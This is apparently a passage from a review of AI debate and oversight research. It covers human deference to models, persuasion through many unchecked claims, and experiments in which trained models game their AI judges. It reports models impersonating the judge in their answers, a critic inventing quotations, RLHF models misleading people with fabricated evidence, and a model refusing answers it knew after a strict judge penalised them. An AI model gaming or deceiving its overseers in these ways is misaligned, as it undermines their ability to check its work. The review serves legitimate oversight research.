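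Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is close to a debate with one turn per side. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they deferred to the model less. Talking to the model multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who had not seen the two arguments. Those who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. This matters for oversight because a supervisor's job is to catch the model's mistakes, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

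Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. A more capable model might contradict itself less often, so this way of catching errors may stop working.

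The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on the same kinds of subject. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the internet. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as people were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would send a newcomer in a useful direction.

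After doing research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the study, when they earned $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favoring evidence for what one already believes. People may have checked a true detail in GPT-4's explanation and taken it as support for the conclusion.

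That is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. These were hard questions, and an internet search might have misled someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer. In the closest comparison, ten people who did the research without AI help were also right 73% of the time. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people judge better without seeing the answer, but reading answers that were right three times out of four did not give people in the main study a clear advantage.

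### Longer arguments and more claims

The verbose detective debates changed the number of words and the number of reasons at the same time. Much larger experiments on political persuasion suggest that the number of claims matters more than length.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had AI models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. They told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

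When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Listeners therefore heard roughly twice as many true claims when it was told to use facts, but also more than four times as many false ones.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. A model rewarded for persuading people might therefore become less accurate as a side effect of making more claims, without learning to lie.

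A later experiment limited how much an AI system could say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first found that AI models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had trained for about eight hours with a tool for studying the AI system's methods. The researchers then made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its effect on opinions dropped by 4.2 points, and its advantage over the trained debaters disappeared.

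The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the limits must have caused the drop. But the limits changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A separate analysis found that persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words.

Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

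Other studies of length offer less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that longer replies in discussions were more likely to persuade both people and AI judges. People who write longer replies may also have better arguments, so this doesn't show that length was the cause. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the length and found that longer messages were more persuasive, especially on questions with objective answers, but it tested them on AI models rather than people.

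None of these persuasion experiments with people shows that more claims lead to wrong verdicts in a debate, because the political questions had no correct answers and nobody argued the other side. An opponent could expose some of the false claims, but one with room to answer only five could not rebut all 37. A length limit therefore keeps the honest side from having too much to rebut, but a tight one can leave it too little room to explain why an argument is misleading, as happened in OpenAI's physics debates.

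Warning people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them might help in ordinary conversations. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), chatbots are less persuasive when people know this. Debate judges already know that both debaters are meant to persuade them, so a warning would probably add little.

### Which effects would isolated judges avoid?

A judge who sees only one claim can't be swayed by who spoke first or by how many other claims a side has made. Anchoring would also lose most of its effect, because it depends on repeating the same fact in speech after speech. If these effects are large, they are a reason to prefer recursive debate or claim trees to a debate that the judge reads from beginning to end.

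Judging each claim in isolation would not remove jargon, since jargon fits inside a single claim. The jargon might do more harm that way, because the judge might not see the opponent's plainer account of the same evidence. The same is true of some fallacies. One of the errors in the detective debates was the straw man, in which a debater attacks a distorted version of what the other side said. A judge who sees only the attack can't look back through the debate and see that the opponent never made that claim.

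## Training AI systems against a judge

In the detective debates, researchers chose the rhetorical devices and had a model write them in. An AI system can pick up such devices in training without anyone choosing them. It produces many answers, the judge rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more common, whatever the reason for the reward. A flaw in the judge that rarely matters in researchers' tests can therefore decide most of its verdicts by the end of training.

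### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right, and its judge is always correct except that it accepts any answer containing the phrase "as is easily verified". If one answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, the judge is wrong about one answer in 2,500. But answers with the phrase always earn the reward, and other answers earn it 60% of the time, so training favors the phrase. Once every answer contains it, the judge accepts everything, 40% of its verdicts are wrong, and the model gets no more reward for getting more questions right.

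This happens only if the error has a pattern that the model can learn. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One of their graders rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The models learned those answers for the questions they trained on, but on new questions the grader accepted 35–36% of their wrong answers, no more than chance.

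Errors about a whole kind of question did spread. In a training set of 750 questions, one strict AI judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It still knew most of them, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The problem didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five AI judges didn't help, since it rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers.

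Training also affected the form of answers to new questions. When Yue and Vance used a grader that favored long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Mistakes that consistently favor one style of argument are therefore more dangerous in training than the same number of scattered mistakes.

### Adding an opponent during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests whether an opponent can stop a model from exploiting its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. The researchers trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout. The judge could solve about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems by itself. The model in training started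 slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. The judge does this eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor. In the debate version, Bob, who is the same model with different instructions, critiques her solution before the judge decides. His reward is the share of verdicts against her. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer.

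In the baseline, Alice soon exploited the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began adding comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the correct answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

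At their peaks, the baseline was right 72.63% of the time and debate 74.74%. A model that the researchers rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.30%. The "performance gap recovered" is the share of the distance between the first and last of these figures that debate covered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

So the 45% amounts to about two percentage points. It is also imprecise, because the top figure comes from a single training run. At the lower end of that run's uncertainty range, 75.85%, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Accuracy under debate also didn't collapse after its peak, which is the more useful result because developers can't tell when a model has peaked without an answer key. A baseline they trained too long would lose much more than two points.

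### Keeping the critic in check

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. According to the team's summary, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers therefore penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. But the limit has a drawback, as it did in OpenAI's physics debates, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

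Even short critiques were not very honest. Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities and used bold type and capital letters. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did later, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations and falsely said that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge.

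The team mostly doesn't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's solutions improve. They can improve even when the judge is often misled, because training responds to differences in reward. If Bob's bluster leads the judge to accept only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, many verdicts are unfair, but Alice still does better by being right. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result from 2026 experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which a critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious objections, yet the solutions became more accurate. The problems in those experiments were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training, so the results provide less evidence about how debate handles hard problems. Unfair verdicts would still be a failure for someone who relies on the verdict itself, as judges did in the human trials.

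Kenton and colleagues also tried making solutions easier to check without adding a critic. They had Alice write short, numbered steps so that the judge could assess each one in turn. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting distracted the model from the mathematics. Because the judge still saw the whole solution, the experiment didn't test judging each step in isolation, but it did show that dividing a solution into small steps didn't stop her accuracy from falling.

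### When a critic helps the judge

It isn't clear whether the critic has to train alongside the model it criticizes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and choosing the ones its judge favored. On coding problems, choosing solutions this way made them less accurate, and adding a critic fixed this. Choosing the most persuasive critiques as well brought no clear further gain. By contrast, in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. Picking the best of ten or twenty answers is a much weaker search than a long training run, and it doesn't let the model learn a trick on one question and reuse it on another. An untrained critic may be good enough only until the model it criticizes learns such tricks.

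Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what a judge needs to benefit from debate. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the problem, a proposed answer and the proposer's defense of it. In the debate version, the judge also saw whether a critic agreed with the answer and the critic's reasons. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

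The successful pairs were the ones in which the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In those three pairs, judges with a critic did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, the rate fell from 61–82% without a critic to 16–53% with one, because the judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

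Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. Elasky and colleagues later described the requirement more simply in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), as a minimum level of ability in the judge. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that further replies added nothing. But they measured individual verdicts without training any models on them, so the result doesn't show whether replies would protect a judge during training, as Alice's reply did.

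### Better judges are harder to fool

A model can exploit a judge that is stronger than itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on grade-school mathematics against various judges, nearly all of them at least as large as the model in training. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 model-judge pairings where Wang tracked it. But the models' average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings, and in some it fell sharply. In the worst case, the acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

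The wrong answers that the best judge accepted were often fluent and nearly right. One solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The best judge accepted 16–22% of wrong answers at the start of training and about half of them later. The other judges eventually accepted 76–99%.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69). Testing a judge in advance is therefore worthwhile, although even the best one got much worse. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that judges are fooled more when they are weaker than the model, but in two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to settle whether a judge's initial accuracy or its lead over the model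 matters more.

Wang also rewarded the models directly for correct answers. The larger model then improved by 5.4 points, so the AI judges were probably why it did not improve when trained against them. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with perfect rewards.

### Training debaters on human verdicts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success in training debaters. An earlier attempt, described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not made judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of questions about hidden stories as the human trials. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on people's verdicts from two of those trials, so it is closer to a human judge than the other judges here.

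Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge didn't raise it. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself. Debaters that did well with this judge also did well with GPT-4o as the judge (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for advisers was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks suited to one judge.

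Rebuttal seemed to contribute little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with one adviser. It was right 75% of the time when it read two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage over one adviser therefore came from hearing both sides, and the opponent may have helped mainly by discouraging empty persuasion during training.

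### More convincing but not more correct

If people have similar weaknesses, a system trained on their approval could learn to convince them without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on automatic substitutes for human approval, then had people judge the results. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check answers about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check a program.

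| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward learned from verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward learned from general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

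The models' answers barely became more correct. The models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the students' tests, which the models had never seen. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often.

This evidence is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training code probably caused much of the effect. For example, the software had cut off about 35% of the programming prompts before the model saw them. When they fixed the main problems in one experiment, training seemed to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading. Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training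 on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

The trial is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It is better evidence that models trained on a flawed reward can mislead people. The bugs may explain what the models learned, but not why people then approved so many more of their wrong answers.

### How well AI judges stand in for people

Some of the tricks in these experiments, such as putting a fake comment from the judge in a solution, would probably fail on people. Long critiques and invented quotations are more worrying, since people are also swayed by the number of claims an AI system makes and often fail to notice false ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a much more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

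Even an AI judge that usually agrees with people may be a poor substitute for them in training. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small AI judge compared pairs of arguments that people had also rated. It had no consistent preference for a third of the pairs, and for the rest it agreed with people 78.5% of the time. Training would push AI debaters toward the cases where the judge and people disagree. They might learn tricks that no person would fall for, and the experiment might miss tricks that work only on people.

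Mathematics is also an unusually favorable subject, because the judge can redo a sum that the critic questions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained on open-ended requests, where the judge has no such check. The model scored well partly by rewriting the user's instructions as specific requirements that its own answer met. A judge that accepted those requirements might mark down a competing answer for missing them.

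Developers may never ask people to judge most training debates. The Google DeepMind team expects AI judges to supply the rewards, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time. People would design the rules and audit the results. Human errors could still reach the AI judge through the verdicts that developers use to train or test it. The example of the missing capitals shows how a few consistent errors about one kind of question could spread. Auditors would need to check accuracy on each kind of question, because the average can look normal even if the judge often errs on one kind.

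Except for Guan and Hou's small prover-estimator experiment, these studies used judges that read the whole exchange, so they provide little evidence about training with a judge that sees only a leaf. Such a judge might benefit from seeing less rhetoric, but debaters could steer toward the leaves it gets wrong. No one appears to have measured which effect is larger.
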